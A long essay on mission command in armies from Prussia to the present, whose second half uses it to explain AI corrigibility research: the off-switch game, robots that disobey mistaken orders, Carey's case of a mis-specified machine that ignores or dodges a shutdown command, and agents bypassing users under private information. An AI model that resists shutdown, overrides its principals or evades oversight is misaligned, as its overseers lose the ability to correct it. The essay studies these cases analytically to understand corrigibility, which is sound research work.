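Steinmetz and François served in the army that the United States, Britain and NATO later took as their model. Historians who have checked the records found that its captains did not always improvise within their generals' intent as freely as admirers often say. The armies that borrowed the idea have had trouble practising it.

### How Prussia came to it

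The U.S. Army traces mission command, or Auftragstaktik, to the reforms after Jena in 1806. The historian Stephan Leistenschneider, who wrote the first scholarly study of its origins, dates it to about fifty years later. His research has never appeared in English, but David Stahel's *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, an Australian Army journal article, summarises it. In December 1858 Prussia's prince regent ordered his generals to stop intervening too early in their subordinates' work, because this kept officers from learning to act independently.

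Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of staff, told the commanders of large units in 1869 that the higher the authority, the shorter and more general its orders should be. Each lower headquarters would add whatever precision seemed necessary, according to the passage that Small Wars Journal reprints. Practice was uneven. Steinmetz attacked far too eagerly at Gravelotte, while General August von Goeben wrote on the eve of the battle that he kept having to tell his subordinates to act independently.

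The so-called normal-tacticians thought the new approach would break up the army's attacks. They argued that infantry tactics had become so complicated that units could concentrate their fire only if they all used the same drilled formations. The field manual of 1888 rejected their view, but the argument continued until German officers had studied the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War. The drill regulations of 1906 then confirmed the new approach. Prussia and Germany took nearly fifty years to get from the first order to a reasonably settled doctrine, and they reformed officer education during that time.

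### How much the Germans delegated

In Task & Purpose's *Don’t Believe All Those Stories About The Germans And Mission Command*, the historian Jonathan Boff argues that the German high command mostly micromanaged during the First World War instead of practising Auftragstaktik. It delegated seriously only for a few months from August 1916, after Hindenburg and Ludendorff took over. Ludendorff then took back control and eventually told front-line divisions where to put individual anti-tank batteries. Boff's argument concerns divisions and above, and he accepts that platoon and company commanders may have had more freedom.

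After the war, the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, including 4,000 officers, so it could be very selective. It trained many of the people it kept to do jobs above their own rank. Its officers also argued about radio, which some thought reduced the need for subordinates to act independently because superiors could now talk to them during a battle.

The historian Marco Sigg studied three German divisions in the Second World War, and his findings suggest that radio reduced independent action. Officers at the lower tactical levels seldom acted independently without first consulting a superior, because communications had improved and commanders stayed far enough forward to direct them closely. A 1944 document from the head of training for a reserve army gave the proportions as "Deviation from the order 5%, adherence to it 95%."

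Senior commanders often took more freedom than they were given, and sometimes acted against the intent of their orders. Sigg blames ambition, rivalry and a habit of exaggerating what an attack could achieve.

Sigg's divisions were mostly defending on the Eastern Front in 1942 and 1943, so attacking units may have behaved differently. The 5 percent figure was also one official's summary rather than a count. And an officer whose orders leave the method open can use a lot of judgement without deviating from them. The findings are therefore evidence against the idea that captains constantly rewrote their orders, but are less informative about how much freedom those orders gave.

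### What the copies left out

The US Army used much of the language of mission command long before it looked to Germany for a model. Its 1905 regulations warned that an order "should not trespass on the province of the subordinate". In the late 1970s, after Vietnam, the Army was preparing to fight a larger Soviet force in Europe, and some of its thinkers studied German campaigns against the Red Army and interviewed former German generals. The 1982 edition of *FM 100-5* drew on this interest. Britain put mission command into its published doctrine in 1989. The 2019 US manual implements a standing NATO agreement on the command of allied land forces.

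The US Army began with intent statements, which officers can learn to write quickly, but the German practice also relied on long common training. According to The Strategy Bridge's *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach*, officer education and command culture have to develop together, and the US Army is about a hundred years behind, though that estimate is polemical. The military writer Donald Vandergriff similarly argues, in a book reviewed in Modern War Institute's *Can Mission Command Actually Work*, that the Army spent too much on command technology and too little on educating junior leaders.

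The Germans also tried to keep people together. In the Second World War they usually sent replacements to the front in groups linked to a particular division, while the Americans sent them individually to whichever unit was short. American officers also changed posts often in peacetime, which similarly kept them from staying with the same people.

The other missing element was tolerance of honest error. The German field manual of the 1930s treated hesitation as a worse fault than a wrong decision. American doctrine contains similar statements, but Doug Orsi and Bobby Mundell, retired colonels writing in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, argue that when something goes wrong, the Army tends to write a checklist and make the whole chain of command approve similar decisions in future.

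The interwar US Navy did more to prepare its officers for mission command. Task & Purpose's *What Today’s Army Can Learn from the Interwar Navy About Mission Command* describes how the Naval War College taught officers a standard way of assessing a situation and refined it from 1929 to encourage subordinates' initiative. Officers could use their own judgement and still work towards the same objective because they had learned to reason about problems in the same way.

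There are good reasons not to copy everything about the German army before 1945. Stahel points out that it valued delegation only for its military results, whereas today's German and Australian armies also insist on caring for their soldiers and holding leaders accountable.

### Comparing whole armies

The best-known comparison is Martin van Creveld's *Fighting Power* (1982), which looks for reasons why German units fought better than American ones in the Second World War. It compares the two armies' doctrine, organisation, training, replacement systems, medals and punishments. For evidence that German units did fight better, van Creveld relied largely on the analyst Trevor Dupuy, who estimated that German soldiers inflicted casualties at about a 50 percent higher rate than they suffered from the British and Americans facing them.

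John Sloan Brown, a US Army officer and historian, later challenged Dupuy's calculations. Even if Dupuy was right, delegated command was only one of many differences that van Creveld listed. The Germans also put more effort into keeping units cohesive and choosing officers, and the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed.

Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) comes closer to a test, because it also looks at changes within one army. It compares North Vietnam with South Vietnam and Iran with Iraq, examining each army's promotion, training, command arrangements and flow of information, and how well its units handled basic tactics and complex operations. Rulers who feared a coup tended to promote loyalists, restrict training and keep decisions at the top, and their armies usually fought badly. After defeats by Iran in 1986, Saddam Hussein relaxed some of these practices,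 and Iraqi units did much better in 1988.

Saddam changed several practices at about the same time, though, so the improvement can't be attributed to command arrangements. The new arrangement also wasn't mission command in the German sense, since the Iraqi offensives of 1988 were carefully scripted and heavily rehearsed. The case is better evidence that political interference damages an army than that junior officers should improvise.

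In *Transforming Command* (2011), Eitan Shamir used historical case studies to examine how the American, British and Israeli armies adopted mission command. He found mixed success in all three, with each army interpreting the idea through its existing culture. His case studies show well why adoption stalled, but they don't measure how much adoption improved fighting. The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019) applies his framework to the US Army and concludes that, without change, the Army is unlikely to produce the command culture its doctrine describes.

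Israel's campaigns in Sinai in 1956 and 1967 also allow a rough before-and-after comparison. *Beyond Auftragstaktik* (Lythgoe, 2020) describes how the army gave divisions and corps more control after the poorly coordinated 1956 campaign. In 1967 they coordinated their brigades much better and won decisively. Israel Tal's division improvised so much that its battle barely resembled the plan, while Ariel Sharon's carried out a tightly controlled attack on a fortified position. Lythgoe credits the army's ability to fight both ways. But Israel also destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the first morning of the 1967 war, which would have helped under any system of command.

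### Why delegation is hard to isolate

Orsi and Mundell illustrate the main difficulty with two infantry companies whose commanders both do what the doctrine recommends. One gives the platoon leaders a lot of freedom because they are experienced and competent. The other keeps tighter control because the platoon leaders are inexperienced and the mission is complicated.

If a researcher compared how the companies perform, the first company would probably do better even if the freedom had no effect, because its commander gave that freedom to people who were already good. Comparing armies raises the same problem, since an army that trains and selects its officers well can safely delegate more.

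An experiment can avoid this by assigning the command style. CNA, a US research organisation, helped the Naval War College run one in spring 2002, with teams from the college and from the naval and air force academies. In an online game, each player controlled sensors of varying reliability, and the team searched a small grid for hidden missile launchers. Each team played under different styles: "command by direction", "command by plan" and "command by influence". Command by influence is the closest to mission command, because the commander relies mainly on conveying an aim.

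Teams seemed to do better under command by direction, both at locating the launchers and building a shared picture of the situation. Technical and logistical problems made the data unreliable, and CNA treated the result as a reason for more experiments. The game was also small and simple enough for one person to direct sensibly. The result is a reminder that delegation has no automatic advantage, though it doesn't show what would happen to a brigade that lost its radios.

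### "Confusing or insincere"

In 2019 General Stephen Townsend, who led the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command, admitted in a US Army article that many soldiers "find the idea of Mission Command confusing or insincere." He told Army Times that there was "too much top down direction." When he explained mission command to junior commanders in the field, they knew what it meant but "didn't believe it."

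Townsend blamed part of this on how the Army had prepared units for Iraq and Afghanistan, when higher headquarters arranged much of the training and set everyone's schedule. He remembered that as a company commander he could tell a staff officer who wanted an equipment inventory that it wasn't on that week's schedule, and his battalion commander would back him up.

Orsi and Mundell reviewed 52 papers that Army War College students wrote on mission command and found recurring complaints about excessive bureaucracy at home bases. Leaders had to complete a travel-risk worksheet even for a leisure trip. Officers who need approval for routine matters get little practice making their own decisions, yet the Army then expects them to act boldly in combat.

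The Army was already rewriting its manual when Townsend made his remarks, and published the new version that summer. It clarified the terminology and added competence to the principles of mission command. Stenson and Crisco also mention new material on the role of subordinates and how to train them. The new manual restored some of what the Army had neglected when it borrowed the idea, although a manual can't replace training.

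The results of the Army's own survey were more positive. *2015 Center for Army Leadership Annual Survey of Army Leadership (CASAL)* (Riley, Cavanaugh and colleagues, 2016) analysed answers from 20,015 uniformed leaders, from sergeants to colonels.

| Survey item, late 2015 | Favourable answers |
|---|---|
| Immediate superior is effective at the principles of mission command | 71–78%, depending on the principle |
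| Subordinates can decide how best to do their duties | 76% |
| Unit members may learn from honest mistakes | 75% |
| Senior leaders encourage different points of view (junior sergeants only) | 51% |

These figures don't necessarily contradict Townsend. The survey mostly asked about the respondent's own superior and unit, and Riley and colleagues note that people rate their immediate boss more favourably than leaders in general. Higher ranks also give more favourable answers. If a quarter of leaders don't think their unit can learn from honest mistakes, that could still be "many" soldiers. But Townsend was reporting conversations, and a survey taken more than three years earlier can't show whether things had got worse.

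The survey also found that superiors who practise mission command tend to have subordinates with better morale and more trust. The same people rated the boss and reported the morale, so some of this link may come from soldiers who like their boss giving good marks for everything. The survey doesn't show whether their units would fight better.

### Switching between loose and tight control

Two articles in *Joint Force Quarterly*, a journal of the US National Defense University, argue that enthusiasts have made delegation an end in itself. *The Trouble with Mission Command* (Hill and Niemi, 2017) proposes that whoever best understands a situation should make the decision, whether that is a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far away. Under this approach, which it calls "flexive command", commanders would consider how fast decisions must be made, how complex the problem is,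 how hard it is to communicate, and what the political consequences of failure would be. They would keep tight control of a naval blockade that might start a nuclear war, but delegate in a scattered fight with bad radios.

Hill and Niemi also question whether clear intent makes a subordinate decide as the commander would. They think outstanding military judgement is rare, so captains given more freedom will make more varied decisions, some of them bad. Shattuck's results are consistent with this. Hill and Niemi respond to the argument that officers resent micromanagement by saying that defeat and death hurt morale even more.

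Lythgoe agrees that more delegation isn't always better, and thinks admirers of the Germans overlook their planning. At Sedan in 1940, Guderian's corps had rehearsed its river crossing extensively and issued a detailed order. When one division pushed ahead into a vulnerable position, Guderian hurried tanks across the river to support it.

He also argues that the shared understanding of commander's intent weakens over time. Officers agree on the intent while picturing how the battle will probably go, and as events diverge from that picture, they start to interpret it differently. He therefore proposes a repeated cycle in which the commander coordinates the units, sends out the plan, lets subordinates act, and uses their reports to coordinate again.

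Doctrine already tells commanders to fit the degree of control to the situation, which is the obvious answer to both articles. Lythgoe replies that in practice American commanders who try to do this end up controlling too much, because they distrust their subordinates or dislike risk.

His reply also creates a difficulty for Hill and Niemi. Ludendorff presumably thought he understood the situation best when he was placing anti-tank batteries, and a senior officer deciding who understands best is tempted to choose himself. Subordinates also need practice, and a commander who delegates only when the radios fail may find that nobody below him is used to deciding.

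### Headquarters can watch

Live video makes the temptation stronger. In early 2022, some Ukrainian crews recorded drone footage on memory cards, which people sometimes carried to a computer. According to CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*, drone positions now stream video in real time over Starlink satellite terminals.

In Modern War Institute's *Drones Have Changed the Battlefield. They Have Not Solved the Command Problem*, Roger McDermott, a specialist on the Russian military, warns of "technologically enabled micromanagement". A brigade commander can now watch events that only a platoon or company commander would once have seen, and can send instructions almost at once. But a symbol on a screen doesn't show whether the company's leader has slept in two days, or whether the soldiers trust their new replacements. McDermott also expects electronic warfare to keep interrupting the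 links, which would leave units used to close direction on their own at the worst moments.

His main historical example is Aleksandr Svechin, who commanded a Russian regiment in 1915. Higher headquarters ordered Svechin to stay forward and protect a neighbouring corps, but the order arrived hours after he had started to withdraw. His division then sent him something close to a reprimand. When Svechin confronted the division's commander, he learned that the commander approved of the withdrawal and that headquarters had written the rebuke mainly to protect itself in its dealings with the other formation. A live communications link might have prevented the delay in the order, but it would not have removed headquarters' reason for sending the rebuke.

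McDermott describes the danger but doesn't measure how often Ukrainian or Russian commanders give in to it. Sigg's German divisions are better evidence that close contact reduces independent action, though they don't show that the units fought worse as a result. Commanders who can watch their units don't always interfere. General Wallace watched Perkins's advance into Baghdad on a tracking screen and let him continue. On Hill and Niemi's view, a commander who can see more may sometimes be right to step in. Whether headquarters can see enough to do so probably depends on the decision. Drone video may be enough to warn a company about tanks behind the next hill, but it is much less useful for judging whether the company is fit to attack them.

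## The mathematics of asking, acting and deferring

Hill and Niemi's rule, that whoever best understands a situation should make the decision, has a close counterpart in AI theory. Over the past decade computer scientists, many of them at the University of California, Berkeley, have worked out when a machine that is unsure what its principal wants should act, when it should ask, and when it should let a human stop it. Their basic model fits the example of the captain at the river well enough that we can use it to calculate the captain's best choice.

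### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a human and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same score. The score depends on what the human wants, which the human knows and the machine doesn't. The machine starts with a probability for each possible aim and updates those probabilities as it observes the human's actions. Researchers have also called these games "hidden-goal" problems and "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

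*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts assistance games with the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate a system's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more common. An answer that only looks right can get a good rating, and since the ratings usually concern a single reply, the system gains little by asking a question first. In an assistance game, the score depends on the human's real aim, so the system gains nothing by fooling the human, and asking a question can improve its score later.

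The shared score is a strong assumption because it rules out a subordinate like Steinmetz, who wanted a fight whether or not it suited Moltke. A machine in an assistance game overrides its human only when it calculates, rightly or wrongly, that the human will be better off.

### The off-switch result

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to one decision. A robot considering an action can act without giving the human a chance to object, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off.

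Let u be the action's value to the human, which may be negative. The robot doesn't know u, but it assigns a probability to each possible value. E[...] means the average weighted by those probabilities. Doing nothing has a value of 0.

- Acting yields E[u].
- Doing nothing yields 0.
- Deferring yields E[max(u, 0)], because a human who judges correctly allows the action when u is positive and stops it when u is negative.

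For every u, max(u, 0) is at least as large as both u and 0. The same holds for the averages, so deferring is never worse than acting or doing nothing. It is strictly better than both if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, because deferring avoids the harm the robot could cause by acting and gains the benefit it could miss by doing nothing.

The argument holds even for a robot that is 99 percent sure its action is good. It is a case of an older result in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. The human's verdict is useful because it depends on u, and the robot would have no reason to wait for a switch operated by lightning.

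A robot that is certain about u gains nothing by waiting, and if the human sometimes makes mistakes, the robot does better by preventing the human from interfering. This formalizes a remark by Stuart Russell, one of the paper's four authors, that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

The result covers only part of what researchers want from a "corrigible" AI system, meaning one that people can correct. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists the four conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. The system should tolerate or help its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it should not manipulate or deceive them. It should also tend to repair broken safety measures and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. The off-switch game deals only with the first condition, and only for a single decision.

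### Working the hill and the ford

The captain's company is holding a hill, the bridge is gone, and there is an undefended ford upstream. For simplicity, suppose the captain must move everyone or no one. Leaving the hill is worth +10 if the brigade only wants a crossing, and −20 if holding it protects something the company doesn't know about. Staying is worth 0. The numbers are invented, and only their ratio affects the choice.

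If the captain is 70 percent confident that the brigade only wants a crossing, the expected value of leaving is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. The expected value of asking a superior who knows the answer is 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the captain stays put, which is worth 0, whenever the answer is no.

In the off-switch game, the answer is free and immediate. On a battlefield, the enemy may occupy the ford before the reply arrives. If the chance of this is d, asking yields 7 × (1 − d), which is better than acting until d reaches about 86 percent. A captain who is 95 percent confident gets 8.5 from acting and 9.5 from asking with no delay, so acting is better once d exceeds about 11 percent.

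| | 70% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the hill without asking | 1 | 8.5 |
| Ask, and get a correct answer in time | 7 | 9.5 |
| Risk of losing the ford above which acting is better | 86% | 11% |

For any confidence p, gain G and loss L, asking beats acting when

d × p × G < (1 − p) × L

The left side is the expected loss of opportunity from waiting, and the right side is the expected harm that asking avoids. The Army's default of acting when in doubt works well when the left side is large but badly when L is very large. If leaving the hill wrongly were worth −200 instead of −20, even the captain who is 95 percent confident should ask, however likely the ford is to be lost, and should stay put if asking is impossible.

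A good backbrief moves the captain from the first column towards the second. The captain can ask, "Is the hill only there to cover the bridge?" on the afternoon before the operation, when waiting for the answer risks nothing. If the answer is yes, the captain can act that night without calling, and if it is no, the captain knows to stay. Asking then is worth the full 7 on average, with no deduction for delay. A unit that does backbriefs well should therefore need to ask fewer questions during the operation.

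This works only if the captain becomes better informed as well as more confident. Suppose the captain feels 95 percent sure but is right only 70 percent of the time, and the risk of losing the ford is 20 percent. The captain will leave without asking, because leaving appears to average 8.5 and asking 7.6. The true averages are 1 for leaving and 5.6 for asking. This mistake is plausible, since confidence was a poor guide in the Singapore experiment.

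### Superiors who get it wrong

The off-switch result also assumes that the human judges correctly. Suppose the captain's superior gives the wrong answer with probability e. At 70 percent confidence, the captain now gets the 10 only when the superior correctly says yes, and suffers the −20 when the superior wrongly says yes:

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

Asking still beats acting until e reaches about 46 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the value of asking is 9.5 − 10.5e, and asking stops being better than acting once the superior is wrong about one time in ten. A tired staff officer who hasn't seen the ford could easily be that unreliable. With a 10 percent chance of delay and a 10 percent chance of error, asking is worth about 5.1 to the less confident captain, who should still ask, and about 7.6 to the more confident one, who should go.

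Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. They use a more realistic pattern of error than a fixed e, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's estimate of u follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring is

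Δ = σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here r measures how much more likely the human is to approve as the action gets better, and c is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring therefore helps when the robot is very uncertain and the human tends to approve good actions and reject bad ones, but not when the robot already has strong evidence and the human often overrules it.

*The Off-Switch Game* assumes particular forms for the robot's belief and the human's errors. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removes those restrictions and finds that the robot's choice always depends on just five statistics. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that this analysis models an irrational human as someone who picks the worst option, and people rarely err that way.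 They instead model a human who makes ordinary mistakes and reach much the same conclusion, that the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the human wants.

Benavoli and colleagues also show what happens when the human has no settled preference. Someone forced to choose between two options they can't compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A machine that assumes a definite preference will take this for unreliable judgement, and so has reason to defer less. That would be a mistake with the sales manager who hasn't decided whether the report should reassure the board. The machine should leave the matter open, and Benavoli and colleagues argue that it therefore needs a way to represent that the human doesn't yet prefer either option.

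Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the machine in their model was most useful to the human when its uncertainty matched the evidence. An overconfident machine is hard to correct. But adding doubt beyond what the evidence warranted, to keep the machine deferential, made it less useful, and the loss grew when it had more options to choose from.

A robot can learn from experience when to ask for help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained one on records of 134 simulated missions in tunnel-like spaces, where a remote operator could send it new waypoints. It learned to predict how far it would get alone and how much an intervention would help, so it took account of bad advice as well as its own limitations. In simulation and with real users, it explored more efficiently and sent fewer unnecessary alerts than a robot that called for help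 whenever it got stuck. It helped novice operators without making experts perform worse.

### When obedience is worse than judgement

A machine that always obeys will repeat any mistakes its superiors make. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders from a person who usually, but not always, picks the best action. A robot that treats the orders as evidence of what the person wants, and then does whatever fits that evidence best, does better on average than an obedient robot, unless the person never makes a mistake, in which case the two do equally well.

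In simulations, a robot followed most orders at first. As it learned the person's preferences it disobeyed more, until it followed only the orders that were right. It eventually gained more from disobeying a less reliable person, but that gain took longer to reach because bad orders are also poor evidence of the person's preferences.

This is roughly the argument for disciplined initiative, and it has the same weakness. The robot has to know what kinds of thing the person might care about. When Milli and colleagues left some of these out of its model, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant considerations did much less harm. It made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but the robot still learned the person's preferences in the end. In the river example, a captain who has never considered that the hill might guard something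 will see an order to stay there as a blunder.

They advise designers to aim eventually for robots that decide intelligently when to follow orders, but to err on the side of obedience for now. They also propose a check in which the robot obeys every order for a trial period, ten orders in their experiment, and tests whether its model fits those orders. If it doesn't, the robot keeps obeying. This did better than trusting a faulty model, and no worse than trusting a sound one.

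### A machine with the wrong model

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), Carey (2017) argues that the off-switch result fails when the programmers have made a mistake, which is when people most need an off switch. The result assumes that the machine's probabilities and scoring rule are correct, and a machine with an error in either may have no incentive to let people switch it off.

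Suppose a programmer building a machine to advise the captain enters the value of leaving a hill that guards something as +20 instead of −20. The machine then calculates that leaving is good whether or not the hill guards anything, so it has no reason to ask. If the captain orders it to stay, it treats the order as a mistake, because in its model nobody who understood the situation would give that order. It will leave even if it is quite uncertain about what the captain wants.

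Carey's example uses the same kind of sign error. The machine has a 10 percent chance of having the faulty scoring rule, and in half of those cases the error leads to a loss of 50. The human's average loss from this error is 2.5, more than the best possible score of 2, so the game isn't worth playing. Giving the human a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty machine ignores it. If the programmers hard-code obedience to that command, the human can get an average of 0.9.

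Even that protection fails if the machine can avoid the situations in which the command works. Rewarding the machine for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Carey also tries compensating the machine for exactly what it would lose. This works if dodging the command leaves the machine slightly worse off, but fails if dodging it leaves the machine even slightly better off.

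Carey also shows how the trial period could miss an error. If the machine can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action, it will predict its orders perfectly according to its own records. When the trial ends, it may carry out the bad action every time.

Carey would prefer a small, simple shutdown module that programmers could rigorously verify and that would work no matter how wrong the rest of the system was. The machine would also need to have no incentive to remove or damage the module. Carey thinks it is feasible to describe such a system within the theory but doesn't do so.

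Benavoli and colleagues offer a partial answer by giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority. No amount of success at the task can outweigh it, just as no military advantage lets a captain break the rules of engagement. They admit that this priority would be hard for a machine to learn from examples of human choices. Their approach doesn't fully answer Carey, because someone still has to program or teach the priority correctly. But getting one rule right should be easier than getting every human preference right.

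### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Both of these objections involve someone making a mistake. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a perfectly aligned machine may bypass a perfectly rational human even when neither has made a mistake, because each has private information.

In their example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The user's computer has either an old or a new operating system, and only the user knows which. The assistant obtains code that works on only one of the two, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

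| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| User has the old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| User has the new system | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, the user can't tell which code is waiting, so the user does best to refuse on the old system and accept on the new one, for an average result of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs the old code without asking, since at worst this wastes a little time, and asks only about the new code, which can crash the computer. The average rises to 1.75, and in half the cases the user never gets a chance to say no.

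Garber and colleagues prove a form of Hill and Niemi's rule, showing that if one side knows everything the other does, it can safely make every decision. When each side knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information, or the machine less, can lead the machine to defer less often under the best joint strategy. Extra information for the human never lowers the best achievable score, but it can reduce the human's control.

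A full exchange of information would remove the problem. If the assistant could report which code it had, the user would run only code that worked, for an average of 2. The captain at the river faces a similar problem, because only the captain knows about the ford and only the superior knows why the hill matters. The captain would do much better to report "The bridge is gone, there's an undefended ford a mile and a half upstream, and I recommend securing it" than to ask "May I leave the hill?", which the superior will probably refuse.

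Sometimes the machine can't explain what its sensors have detected. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors have found a failing shelf bracket. If it grabs an item at high speed, the stack will fall. The human operator can't read the sensors and puts the chance of a collapse at 30 percent. The grab is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so the operator expects an average gain of 49 and would approve any request. Asking would lower the payoff by 100 without changing the decision. The robot therefore makes the grab, although its sensors indicate that the shelf will probably collapse.

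The robot and the operator can solve this if both understand in advance that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator would then stop the grab when asked, and asking would be worthwhile as long as the robot thought there was more than about a 12 percent chance that the operator cared about the damage. Tong suggests that keeping requests rare is one way to make them informative. An AI agent that asks permission for every step trains its user to click "yes", and the user then can't tell the one important question from the rest.

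The human may also not be the only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that if the machine could learn the same thing elsewhere, it might prefer to disable its off switch, find out, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore describes deference as "hostage to the information architecture". It presents an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano as the strongest reply. Training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could plausibly make deference a stable disposition, which wouldn't depend on the machine calculating that deferring is worthwhile. It is still unclear whether the disposition would survive in situations unlike the training.

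### Larger games and better signals

For years researchers could solve only assistance games with around ten possible aims or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible aims. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the AI assistant can't see, and the assistant watches the person and tries to help. Each correct block adds a point and each wrong one takes a point away.

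A standard training method produced an assistant that did almost nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong and it learned not to guess. Laidlaw and colleagues' method, AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to predict the blueprint and the person's next action, and plans with those predictions. With a simulated builder, the new assistant built about a quarter of the house, and the builder's actions fell from 245 to 179. Real people rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player broke one misplaced block, the assistant often removed the others like it.

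This shows that a machine can act usefully while unsure of its principal's aim, in a far larger world than in the earlier examples. It gives less evidence about asking, because the assistant could only move, place blocks and break them. It also doesn't answer Carey, because the scoring rule was correct by construction. Human behaviour was harder to model. Laidlaw and colleagues had to use 18 recorded sessions with five people, and models that assumed near-perfect builders predicted real ones badly. They suggest training chatbots similarly, with one language model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging the result. This would give the chatbot a reason to ask clarifying questions, but they haven't tried it.

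*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) examines how a machine should interpret what its human does. In one example, a human and a robot take turns placing blocks, and two are already stacked. The human wants both remaining blocks at the side. The robot assigns a higher probability to a design with one at the side and one on top. The human puts a block at the side, which fits both designs.

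A robot that takes this literally raises its probability on the right design, but not enough. If it began at 20 percent, it can reach at most 33 percent, so it puts the last block on top. If the human had started with the top instead, the robot would have been even more confident in the wrong design. If the robot starts with less than a one-third probability on the right design, no move by the human can correct it.

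The alternative is a robot designed on the assumption that the human knows it is watching. Someone who wanted the mixed design would have put a block on top, because the robot would then certainly have put the last one at the side. So when the human puts a block at the side, the robot can infer that both blocks belong there. It identifies the correct design after one move, whatever it believed before. The proof covers games in which every aim has its own distinguishing action and the human loses nothing by taking it, and the test involved only two shapes.

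Officers read orders this way too. A commander who cared only about the bridge would probably have said "cover the bridge", so "hold the hill" suggests the hill matters for some other reason. This inference is unreliable if the commander chose the words carelessly, as someone writing at midnight might. Other researchers have raised the same worry about robots that read meaning into human actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot responds more strongly to human cues than a literal one does, which gives people more control over the outcome.

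## What AI agents do when instructions are incomplete

The robots in these proofs assign a probability to every aim their human might have. Commercial chatbots and AI agents mostly don't work that way. Their developers describe in ordinary language how a model should handle gaps in a request, then train the model to follow that description, with imperfect results.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that its models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgement in situations that "their instructions don't explicitly address". The guidance now follows five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, takes this to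 mean that the model should grasp what people want instead of following their instructions word for word.

Much of this was already in the previous version, OpenAI (2025), which told models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. If the intent was unclear, the model was to give an answer that held up under several readings or make a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask a question where appropriate. It was to avoid trivial questions by assuming that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would. Agents had to be more careful because they can spend money or delete files. Before a step like these, an agent was to ask for confirmation if the instruction seemed to contradict the user's purpose, or if the user might have left out a "not".

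The 2025 version also required an agent and its user to agree on a "scope of autonomy" that covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must pause. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London and tells the agent to book everything. The agent first replies with a short list that includes two things the user never mentioned, a preference for non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000. The user can correct either before the agent books anything. An agent must ask before going beyond the agreed scope, even if it thinks the user would benefit. But OpenAI warned against very narrow scopes, because users would start approving everything automatically, the problem Tong described.

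Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions of the spec and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The main addition on unstated intent describes two ways a model can err. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in the cases its user didn't foresee, while one that "privately decides" what the user really wants replaces the user's judgement with its own. OpenAI says the model should point out what the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to them. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but it shouldn't act as though they had already changed their mind.

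The new version also covers how to use context such as past conversations and memories, and bars models from getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step. In what looks like a loosening, users can now override the rule about controlling side effects. Mowshowitz dislikes this change, although when he consulted an AI model, the answer was that it made no practical difference. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI accepts that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

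OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company's highest aim, to benefit humanity, can help settle ambiguities in the Spec, but that it doesn't want models to pursue this aim on their own. An army officer may use a superior's purpose in both ways. The captain at the river uses the brigade's intent to interpret the order to hold the hill, and acts directly on that intent once the bridge is gone.

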